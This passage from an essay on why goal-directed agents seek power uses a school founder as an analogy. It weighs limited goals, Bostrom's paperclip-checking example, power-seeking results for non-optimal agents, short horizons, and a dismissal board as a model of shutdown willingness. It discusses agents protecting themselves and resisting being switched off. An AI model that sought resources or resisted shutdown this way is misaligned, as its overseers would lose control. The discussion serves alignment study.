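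A person can also limit the goal. The founder could aim to give 200 children a good education, rather than give everyone the best possible one. This resembles Popper's advice to deal with concrete evils, and Tenenbaum's idea of aiming for enough. If reaching that goal is worth 100 units to him, he will never have a reason to do harm that he counts as worse than 100. But he will also have no reason to make room for the 201st child, who may need a school just as much.

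Even limited goals may be unsafe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it might use ever more resources to check. For the founder, raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth only 0.9 units. He won't hurt anyone for that if he cares about other people even slightly, but if he cares only about the school, it is enough reason to hurt them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results of Turner and colleagues to many agents that don't look for the best outcome. For example, an agent at the fork that picks at random from the rooms that are good enough still goes right two times out of three if all three rooms qualify.

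Shorter horizons would also help, since the least patient agent in the table would give up only 0.4 units to protect itself. But an agent that impatient would never finish developing a vaccine, or do any other good that takes years.

Finally, people can let others stop them. The founder could set up a board of trustees with the power to dismiss him. Thorstad argues that technical methods of making artificial agents easier to switch off have a high "safety tax", meaning that the agents do their work less well. But he also suggests that an agent can want something and still be willing to stop when asked. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk wants to eat it, but drops it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, the founder could want to run the school for thirty years and also want to leave if the trustees ask him to. He would then rely on their judgement, and they might dismiss him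 in the ninth year for a bad reason.
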